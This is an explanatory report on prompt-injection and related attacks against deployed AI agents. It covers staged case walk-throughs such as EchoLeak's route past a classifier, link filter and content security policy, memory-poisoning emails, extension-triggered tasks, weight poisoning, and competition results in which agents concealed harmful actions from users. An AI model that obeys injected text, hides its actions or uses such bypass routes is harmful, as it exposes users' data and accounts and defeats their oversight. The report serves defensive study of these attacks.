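# Attacks on deployed language-model agents, and what protective layers change

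## How a deployed agent is built and where outsiders can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so the model can request actions and use their results. People and companies use agents to sort email, browse the web, and write and run code. Many agents hold access tokens for their owners' accounts, which makes them worth attacking. Owners respond by adding protective layers, which are mechanisms outside the model that inspect, restrict or contain what passes between outsiders, the model and its tools. A layer stops only some attacks and can also interfere with legitimate work. Anyone choosing one needs to know where it sits in the agent and what could still reach the agent by another route.

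The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, applies it to conversational assistants that can execute code, browsing agents and coding agents. The brief notes that each needs different controls. An email assistant is a convenient example because it has all the usual parts.

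### The path of one request

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the software and instructions around the model. Tools are services the model can use, such as a mailbox or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest message and reply that payment will go out on Friday. The request first passes through a gateway, the software that carries messages to and from the agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp. This gateway keeps the connections to those apps open, routes each message and checks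 who is allowed access.

The harness then assembles the text the model will read. It contains standing instructions from the operator (whoever set the assistant up), which might require a polite tone or forbid promises of refunds. It also contains descriptions of the available tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, which also holds the standing instructions. Notes saved from earlier sessions may come next, followed by the user's request.

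The model "never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To search a mailbox for messages from the supplier, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software runs the search with the assistant's credentials, adds the messages it finds to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation, now including the supplier's email, back to the model. The model then produces a second tool call to send a reply, specifying the address and the wording. The software sends the reply and returns a confirmation. The model writes a closing line to the user, and the loop ends.

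That job took two tool calls. Larger jobs take dozens, and the user may see only the final answer. For some tools, such as web search, the model's provider can run the whole loop on its own servers, so several searches may happen before the operator's software receives anything. The operator then can't insert its own checks between searches.

### Four routes in

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can reach or influence it. Every component of an agent widens the attack surface, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Outsiders have four routes to the email assistant.

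**The text the agent reads.** Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the mailbox. If the search brings up a stranger's message with an instruction in it, the model may follow that instruction instead of the user's, because nothing in the design reliably separates instructions from data. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in content that the agent fetches. The attacker needs little access. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, assumes an attacker who can only place text in something the agent will read, and who cannot see or change the user's request, the standing instructions, the model or its defences. An attack can also work without an instruction. In data injection, false information in the text, such as a wrong bank account number in a forged message, can lead the assistant to do the user's task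 wrongly.

**The network interface it listens on.** A gateway has to accept connections, and so do servers that offer a model or tools to other programs. If the owner leaves one open to the internet without adequate protection, an outsider can connect and give orders directly, without deceiving the model. Such a system is usually called an exposed instance. Attackers can also exploit ordinary software flaws through this interface. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists conventional attacks on an agent's runtime and proxies as an external threat, alongside prompt injection.

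Much of the assistant consists of components written by other people. These may include software packages, MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard) and skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and code. An attacker who controls one of these has access to the assistant before the user types anything. The agencies' guidance warns of attackers who publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones. A malicious component can both run code and place text before the model. In the arrangement in OpenAI's guide, whoever writes a tool's description is writing into the same message as the operator.

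**The accounts and credentials it acts with.** The assistant needs a token for the mailbox, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, notes that agents frequently hold tokens for payment and cloud services too. Anyone who steals the token can act as the assistant without going through the model. The Australian Signals Directorate blames this risk on keys that are never changed, shared between agents, or poorly protected. An attacker can also get the agent to use the token for them, without stealing it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The agent's actions then look legitimate in the logs.

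Real attacks often combine these routes. For example, a stranger's email enters as text and does its damage through the mailbox token, and a compromised tool may deliver its instructions as an ordinary search result. The entry point still matters, because a defence at one may not check what comes through another.

### What tools add to a deception

A plain chatbot takes in text and returns text. If a user pastes the forged supplier email into one, the chatbot may write a misleading summary or draft a reply to the wrong person, but the user still has to read it, believe it and send something. The assistant may use the same model and be deceived just as easily, but software carries out the model's next request, so a mistaken reply can be sent without the user doing anything.

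OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The chatbot in the example has a source but no sink. The amount of harm also depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with little effect on a tightly restricted agent could expose data or change systems when used against an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

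A language model alone exposes a prompt, its weights and an output, whereas an agent adds tools, memory, credentials, a file system and channels to other agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, argues that the attack surface grows with the product of these additions rather than their sum. This is an argument about how the parts combine, and nobody has measured the multiplication, but memory shows why it is plausible. An injected instruction normally affects one session, but if the assistant saves it as a note, the harness may load it again a week later, when the user has connected a payment service.

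### Where protective layers sit

Each kind of layer occupies a different place on the assistant's path.

A filter examines text and flags or removes whatever looks like an attack. It might check the supplier's email after the search returns it and before the model reads it. Some filters use fixed patterns, some are trained classifiers, and some are language models, usually called guard models. OpenAI doubts that such filters can catch well-developed attacks, because recognising a manipulative email is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need.

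Checks on actions and data flow come later, between the model's tool call and its execution. Shaw calls this the chokepoint because software can block a call there regardless of what text the model has read. For the assistant, a check might allow replies only to addresses already in the supplier's thread. It might also track where information came from and prevent one correspondent's message from being copied into an email to another. OpenAI's check in ChatGPT looks for cases where information from a conversation would be sent to a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

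Containment limits what the agent can reach, regardless of the model's output. A sandbox is a restricted environment that confines the agent to certain files, programs and network connections. If the mailbox token stays outside the sandbox, code running inside cannot steal it. Human approval is also meant to protect the user when the model has already gone wrong. For example, the assistant drafts an email, and a person decides whether to send it. But people tire of reviewing these requests, and Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

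Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, describes a Google product that runs automated email flows behind a series of classifiers. Each flow has its own identity with only the permissions its task needs, so a flow for sending email cannot open the user's Drive files. Administrators can also require the owner's approval before a flow shares sensitive data outside the organisation, and can set rules on which data a flow may use. The narrow permissions confine a successful injection against an email flow to the mailbox, though access to the mailbox may be most of what the attacker wanted.

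None of these positions covers all four routes. When a thief uses a stolen token from another computer, the request passes through neither the filter on incoming mail nor the approval step in the assistant's own window, so neither can stop it.

### Training the model is a separate defence

Developers also train models to recognise injected instructions and ignore them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls this model hardening and distinguishes it from the fixed rules, filters and user confirmations around the model. Training changes how likely the model is to produce a harmful tool call, while a protective layer acts on the text before it reaches the model, on the call afterwards, or on what the call can access. A guard model is also trained, but it counts as a layer because it is separate from the model that does the user's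 work.

A company that builds on a hosted model usually cannot retrain it, but it can decide what its own software will execute. If the company switches to another model, it keeps the protective layers in its software but loses the old model's training.

It also affects how to read a test. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts a run as defended if the defence prevented the harmful action or if the agent declined to follow the injected instruction. A high score could be due largely to the model rather than the defence. Google therefore runs its simulated attacks with and without each defence to measure what the defence adds.

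### Attack success, utility and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The figure means little unless its author states what counts as one attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counts single attempts. In a public competition, 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts, and success rates across 13 models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts test cases instead, and also measures in how many cases an attack succeeds at least once within a set number of tries. The choice of unit can greatly change the reported rate. Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

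A test also has to define the attacker's goal precisely. Sending email is both the assistant's job and the likely attack, and only the recipient and contents distinguish the two. Shaw scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when every use of the tool the attacker wanted counted, but 1.2% when the call's arguments also had to match the attacker's goal. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* also takes timing into account, and counts an attack as successful even if the defence raises an alert, provided the harm came first.

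Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Careful tests measure it both with and without an attack, since an agent may resist an injected instruction but still fail to complete the user's task, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its utility fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

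A false alarm occurs when a layer flags or blocks legitimate activity, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs in which this happens. The rate overlaps with utility but differs from it, because an alert can briefly interrupt the user without stopping the task, and a task can fail simply because the model can't do it. Shaw found a test that counted the model's own failures as errors by the defence. The flaw was visible because the test gave a high rate of false rejections even for a system with no defence.

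A layer can score very well on one of these measures and still be useless. For example, blocking every tool call reduces both attack success and utility to zero. *CounterSteer* (2026) requires that a defended agent fail to act no more often than the undefended agent does without an attack, because extra refusals can be mistaken for security. Shaw tested a second model as a judge of each tool call and saw no improvement in security, while false rejections rose to 11.5% of legitimate tasks. However, only one of 43 attacks had succeeded without the judge, so the test could hardly have shown a small security benefit.

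Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, because legitimate requests far outnumber attacks in most mailboxes. If an assistant handles 200 legitimate requests a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them, the user sees about 60 false alarms a month. If one real attack arrived that month, its warning would be mixed in with those 60.

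## How text from outside becomes an instruction

Prompt injection works because a language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of input, and either can affect its next tool call.

### One sequence of tokens

Before each step, the harness joins the standing instructions, the user's request and any fetched text into one sequence and converts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text that the model processes as numbers. The model calculates which token is likely to come next given everything before it, adds that token, and repeats. It produces tool calls the same way, so in a call to send an email, the tool's name and the recipient's address are tokens that the earlier text made likely.

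Suppose a stranger's email includes a request to forward recent invoices to another address. The search returns the email, and the harness adds it to the sequence. The model then calculates its next tokens from a sequence that includes the request. If the request influences those tokens enough, the next tool call sends the invoices to the stranger. The surrounding software treats this call like any other because it is correctly formed.

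Chat formats have markers that show whether the operator, the user or a tool supplied a passage, so Rijo (2026) slightly overstates the problem in *Explaining prompt injection* by writing that nothing in the sequence distinguishes the developer's orders from material to be summarised. But the markers are tokens too, and the model only learns in training how much weight to give them. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above third-party text. Rijo notes that such a ranking gives the model a preference but does not partition the text.

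A complete partition would also make agents less useful, because fetched text has to affect what they do. To answer the supplier, the assistant must take an address and perhaps an invoice number from the email. If the user says "send them whatever they need", a request in the email becomes part of the task. The model has to judge which influences the user wanted, and it can be wrong.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, since instructions and data both arrive as tokens. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that SQL injection mostly affects a database, while prompt injection can use any permission or tool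 the application has. They also note that attackers can hide instructions in images and audio, so a filter that reads only text will miss some of them.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker writes directly to the model, usually to extract its hidden instructions or get around a content rule. An agent that controls money is a more valuable target. Brodt and colleagues report that in November 2024, social engineering extracted $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet run by an AI agent called Freysa.

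In indirect injection the user is the victim, and one poisoned page can affect every user whose agent reads it, without extra work by the attacker. Kai Greshake and five co-authors first demonstrated this on deployed applications in February 2023, using web pages to take over Microsoft's Bing Chat and GPT plugins.

Many products share this weakness. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on agents vulnerable to prompt injection. Willison (2025) records in *The Summer of Johann* that by the middle of the month Rehberger had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules, among others. The common cause is the way agents take in text, as so many companies are unlikely to have made the same careless mistake.

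Some attacks fall between direct and indirect. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. When the user clicks, the attacker's words enter the conversation as though the user had typed them. Training a model to rank users above web pages would not help, because the model receives the text as the user's message.

### What an injection needs to do harm

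In June 2025 the developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent must read content from outsiders, have access to private data, and be able to send information out.

An attacker who wants to open a window or delete a file does not need to receive any data. Brodt and colleagues include a case in which calendar invitations caused Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices. In general, then, an attack needs outside content, access to something valuable, and a way to act on it or send it out.

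Removing any one of these makes the email assistant harder to attack or limits the damage. If it reads only messages from colleagues, the stranger's text never reaches the model, and the attacker first has to take over a colleague's account. If it handles outside mail in a session with no access to other messages or files, an attacker who hijacks the model can steal little. If it can read everything but cannot send anything or contact other sites, the attacker may spoil a summary but receives nothing. Each change also removes something the user may want; for example, an assistant that can't read outside mail can't answer suppliers.

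Companies have blocked ways for data to leak from real products. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). An injected prompt could still influence the answer, but the answer no longer contained a link that could send data out.

Defenders can easily overlook a route by which data can leave. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, let an attacker use a crafted email to make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June, and there was no evidence of a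 public campaign against victims.

A list of approved destinations can fail too. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, researchers showed that an attacker could buy an expired web domain for $5 that was still on the approved list.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Its catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711. Copilot met all three conditions: it read email from outside the company, could search the employee's own files and messages, and showed its answers in a program that could load content from the internet. The security firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack in stages:

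1. The attacker sends an email to an employee. It passes Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the outside email along with internal material, and the model reads them together.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It writes an answer that refers to an outside address and places internal data in that reference. The filter that should remove external links misses it.
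4. The employee's program displays the answer and automatically requests content from the address. The request gets past the content security policy, a rule that limits which sites a page may load content from.
5. The attacker's server receives the request, which contains the data.

People call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The employee only has to use Copilot as usual.

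The order in which the researchers got past these protections shows how much it matters to block the routes by which data can leave. After defeating the classifier and the link filter, they could place internal data in an answer, but the employee still had to click a link. They then tried to make the program load the address automatically, but the content security policy blocked the request. The model had obeyed the attacker and retrieved confidential material, but no data left the company without a click until the researchers found a way around the policy.

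Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and disclosed it on June 11. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Its changes reportedly included an option to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, though Copilot may then miss relevant information.

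Researchers showed in 2023 that prompt injection could steal data from Bing Chat. *Trust No AI* also records a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024, in which an injected email caused the assistant to collect data from the inbox and put it in a link that the user had to click. The later EchoLeak attack removed the need for a click, and as far as anyone knows, only researchers ever used it. Given the earlier cases, Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system is too strong.

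### Four reports from July 2026

In July 2026, four teams published findings on agent security within about ten days. Only two of the findings are attacks on a running agent. The four have less in common than The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) suggests, which presents them as one flaw in four forms.

Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These tasks involved the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments. The attacker needed an extension on the user's computer that could run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site. That extension could imitate a user's click, and Claude for Chrome did not check whether a person had clicked.

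An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let extensions give the agent any text. In May, Anthropic limited them to nine fixed tasks, which narrowed the attack considerably because an attacker could still choose a task but could no longer write its instructions. Manifold classes the remaining problem as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the model receives a prompt written by Anthropic. The problem is closer to the confused deputy problem, since the extension misidentifies who requested the task.

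By default, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. Manifold also reported that the agent could start in this mode if its panel opened with a certain setting in the address. Outsiders couldn't reach that setting directly, but another bug might expose it.

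Anthropic acknowledged both reports the day after receiving them in May and then closed them. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said the imitated clicks fell under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the address setting as informational, on the grounds that only the extension set it, for tasks the user had already agreed to run unattended. The Hacker News still found both weaknesses in the version released on July 7. Anthropic had not published a response to the findings or a patch by July 14.

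The other attack on running agents targeted their memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that one email could plant a false memory in a personal-assistant agent and affect what it did in later sessions. The researchers, from Nanyang Technological University, Singapore's A*STAR research agency and Johns Hopkins University, tested OpenClaw and several other agents. In one demonstration described by The Next Web, the email passed ordinary spam filters and reached an inbox connected to an agent through Google sign-in. The article includes no response from the agents' developers.

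Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep and two colleagues altered the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. They needed ten tainted training examples. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The researchers changed their own copy, so they attacked no deployed product and no vendor had anything to fix. A filter on outside text would have had nothing to catch, because the harmful behaviour was already in the weights.

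PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* measures changes to the connectors that link these assistants to services such as Gmail and Slack, but does not present an attack. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such changes, followed 2,517 connectors for six weeks and found that 931 changed. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all 2,517. For each connector, that is about one change every 16 days on average, though most did not change.

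Some of the changes matter a great deal for the three conditions. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, and some of them also gained tools to send email. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. A company might approve a connector because it has no tools for taking action, and the connector might gain one a month later. By the end of June, 283 connectors had also begun adding their own instructions to the model's context, which gives their makers another way to influence the agent. PromptArmor reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied.

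Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes the July findings as working exploits that all entered through content the agent read. Of these four, only the memory attack fits that description. A better filter for incoming text might have stopped the email used in that attack, but it would not have detected an imitated click or altered weights.

### How injected text reaches later sessions

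Injected text can outlast its session if it is stored somewhere the harness will read again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A poisoned email or document in a data store takes effect only when a later search retrieves it. Text in the agent's long-term memory can take effect without a matching search. Their examples are the saved memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, which the application adds to every later conversation.

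OpenClaw, for example, keeps its long-term state in text files, including a profile of the user, standing rules for the agent, and dated notes. The harness loads some of these files at the start of a task, and the model can edit them while working. An edit prompted by an outsider's email therefore carries over to later tasks, where there may be no sign that the information came from a stranger. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* attributes the problem to agents treating retrieved memory as their own experience rather than as input.

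The attack by Zhang and colleagues had to make the agent save a false memory, keep the user from noticing, and change the agent's behaviour in a new session. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. The researchers trained a separate model to write such emails by practising on their own copy of an agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack met all three goals in 87.5% of cases when the agent checked mail in the background, and in 75.0% when a user had asked it to. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so a test using only those would have made both look safe.

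Background work helps the attacker because nobody is watching. Many personal agents check the inbox on a schedule and contact the user only if something seems urgent. Even when the user is present, the agent's reply may not mention that it changed its memory. MiniMax-M2.5 hid the attack less often than other models because it tended to write out its reasoning. When a user had asked for the task, it saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases but concealed the attack in only 21.4%.

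The researchers also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's rate of complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but the user could now find out from the report. If the user skims the report and does nothing, the false memory stays in the agent's files.

The attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases in background runs where memory was stored in Mem0, a separate system that uses a database, instead of in text files. People can read an agent's saved memories in its settings, as TechRadar advises, but many never do. A false memory may also look like an ordinary preference or fact. Once saved, it need not contain an instruction, and its later effect is closer to data injection.

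Configuration files can be more dangerous, because ordinary software acts on them. In July 2026 the security company Intezer reported that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, rewrite the file that lists its MCP servers. After the model changed the file, Kiro's software started a server controlled by the attacker, with the developer's privileges and without another decision by the model. Adversa AI lists the flaw as CVE-2026-10591 and says that version 0.11.130 fixed it.

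### The stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues argue that these attacks now resemble malware and call them "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages and apply the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many of the cases in their list include each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
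| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past a refusal or restriction, often called jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model finds out what tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains where the application can use it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
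| Action on objective | The agent leaks data, spends money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

An attack can skip stages. For example, if an email assistant normally forwards messages when asked, an injected request to forward one may not need to overcome any restriction. Reconnaissance also comes later than in a conventional attack, where a hacker usually studies the target before breaking in. Promptware can use the hijacked model to explore from the inside. Attackers who already know the product can skip reconnaissance, which may be why only one case includes it.

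The paper says at least 21 cases went through four or more stages, although the totals in its table add up to 22. No case went through more than five stages. Morris II, a 2024 demonstration against email assistants, reached five by having the assistant copy the attacker's text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it.

None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 did. Researchers have demonstrated more elaborate attacks as agents have gained tools and memory. These counts don't measure how often criminals use such attacks, because the cases were chosen for their prominence and many were researchers' demonstrations that never harmed anyone.

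The totals also depend on a broad definition of persistence. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, as any unread email might. If that kind of persistence didn't count, EchoLeak and four other cases would drop to three stages, leaving 17 cases with four or more stages.

Attackers still rarely use prompts for command and control. In October 2024 a researcher planted memories in ChatGPT that made it repeatedly check a web page for new commands. A January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, called Reprompt, fetched new prompts from the attacker's server during a session. In other cases the injected text made an agent run code that installed ordinary malware, which gave the attacker remote control. Once the malware is running, the attacker no longer needs the model, and checks on the model's prompts and tool calls cannot stop the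 malware.

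## How often prompt injection is seen and how often it works

Security reports give two kinds of figure for prompt injection: how much injected text is in circulation, and how often such text makes a model do what the attacker wants. The first can rise without the second, because much of the text in circulation is too crude to work.

### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 known phrases, mostly variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. More than half of these were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

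Few of the injections look like attempts to steal. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them for their own pages. In a slightly larger collection that included two other sources, about 4,000 of 15,387 injections were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors as bots, and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. The count is a minimum, since the search could miss injections that were in other languages, used new wording, or appeared in images or on pages behind a login. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page.

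For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google scanned several snapshots of the same archive to measure change over time. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and had people review the results. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no total, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. It found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks. A rate of eight pages in a million is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents.

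Security companies see a different sample, because they monitor customers' traffic and look for malicious sites. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026. In four, attackers tried to make an agent spend money, including a $5,000 transfer to the attacker in one case. In another, the attacker asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%).

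The most elaborate page Unit 42 reported was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working ad checker.

Other reports from 2026 describe attackers' aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts containing instructions for the company's own AI detection systems. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The hidden payment instructions are good evidence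 of what the attackers wanted, but they don't show that any agent paid.

The largest figure comes from Check Point, another security company. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) summarises the company's July report, in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. This share cannot be compared with a share of web pages, because one malicious document can appear in many prompts. If the detector wrongly flagged one prompt in 200, false positives would make up half of that 1%. The fivefold rise is harder to dismiss, but wider use of agents or a change in the detector could account for some of it.

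### What these texts do to a model

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found would work. They picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and people checked each result.

The page's format mattered more than the size of the model. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received it with its code. Most of the injections sit in parts of a page that human readers never see. The code gives the model a clue that someone hid them, but in plain text they look like any other sentence on the page. A harness that reduces pages to plain text to save tokens therefore makes injection somewhat more likely to work.

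Small models obeyed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, obeyed 0.6% across all formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, because about a fifth of the runs that used the page's code failed because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still obeyed it.

These results suggest that the injections now on the web are mostly a nuisance for someone whose assistant runs on a leading model. But the test covered only summaries, and the models had no tools to misuse. The injections were also fixed, and whoever wrote them had probably never tried them against these models.

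### Two public competitions

Competitions show what happens when skilled people work at an attack and can see the results. The security company Gray Swan AI ran two large ones, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers.

The first competition took place in March and April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, each with its own tools and rules. An attack succeeded if it made an agent break a rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in data that it fetched.

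Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Indirect injection succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct injection. The gap was just as clear within a single kind of goal. For forbidden actions, indirect injection succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct injection 4.2%, so the gap did not arise only because participants used indirect injection for easier goals. A likely reason is that developers had trained these models for years to be wary of user requests, but had trained them less on hostile tool results.

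The organisers calculated those percentages by dividing successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts. The paper's overall rate is 12.7%, whereas dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers the second competition, whose results appeared in March 2026. The competition tested only indirect injection, in 41 scenarios, and set a harder goal. The agent had to carry out a harmful action and give the user a final answer that concealed it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model graded the final answer.

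Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools such as email (4.8%) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes its rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed, while a real attacker would have to guess. However, the rates count only harmful actions that the agent concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions, so counting all of them would raise its rate to about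 2%. An unconcealed action can still do harm, for example if the agent has already sent an email by the time the user reads about it.

The second competition used different models, required concealment and counted attempts instead of sessions, so the difference between 27.1% and these lower rates should not be read as a year's progress. Participants in 2026 could also try an attack and read the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

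### Newer models

Most of the models in those competitions now have successors. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests many of the current models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks based on ones the company's researchers had found. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. Rates were much higher for other models, at 33.3% for Grok 4.7 and 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

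PromptArmor advertises the benchmark's high success rates, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. The ranking of models is probably more useful than the absolute rates, although the margins of error for the top few models overlap.

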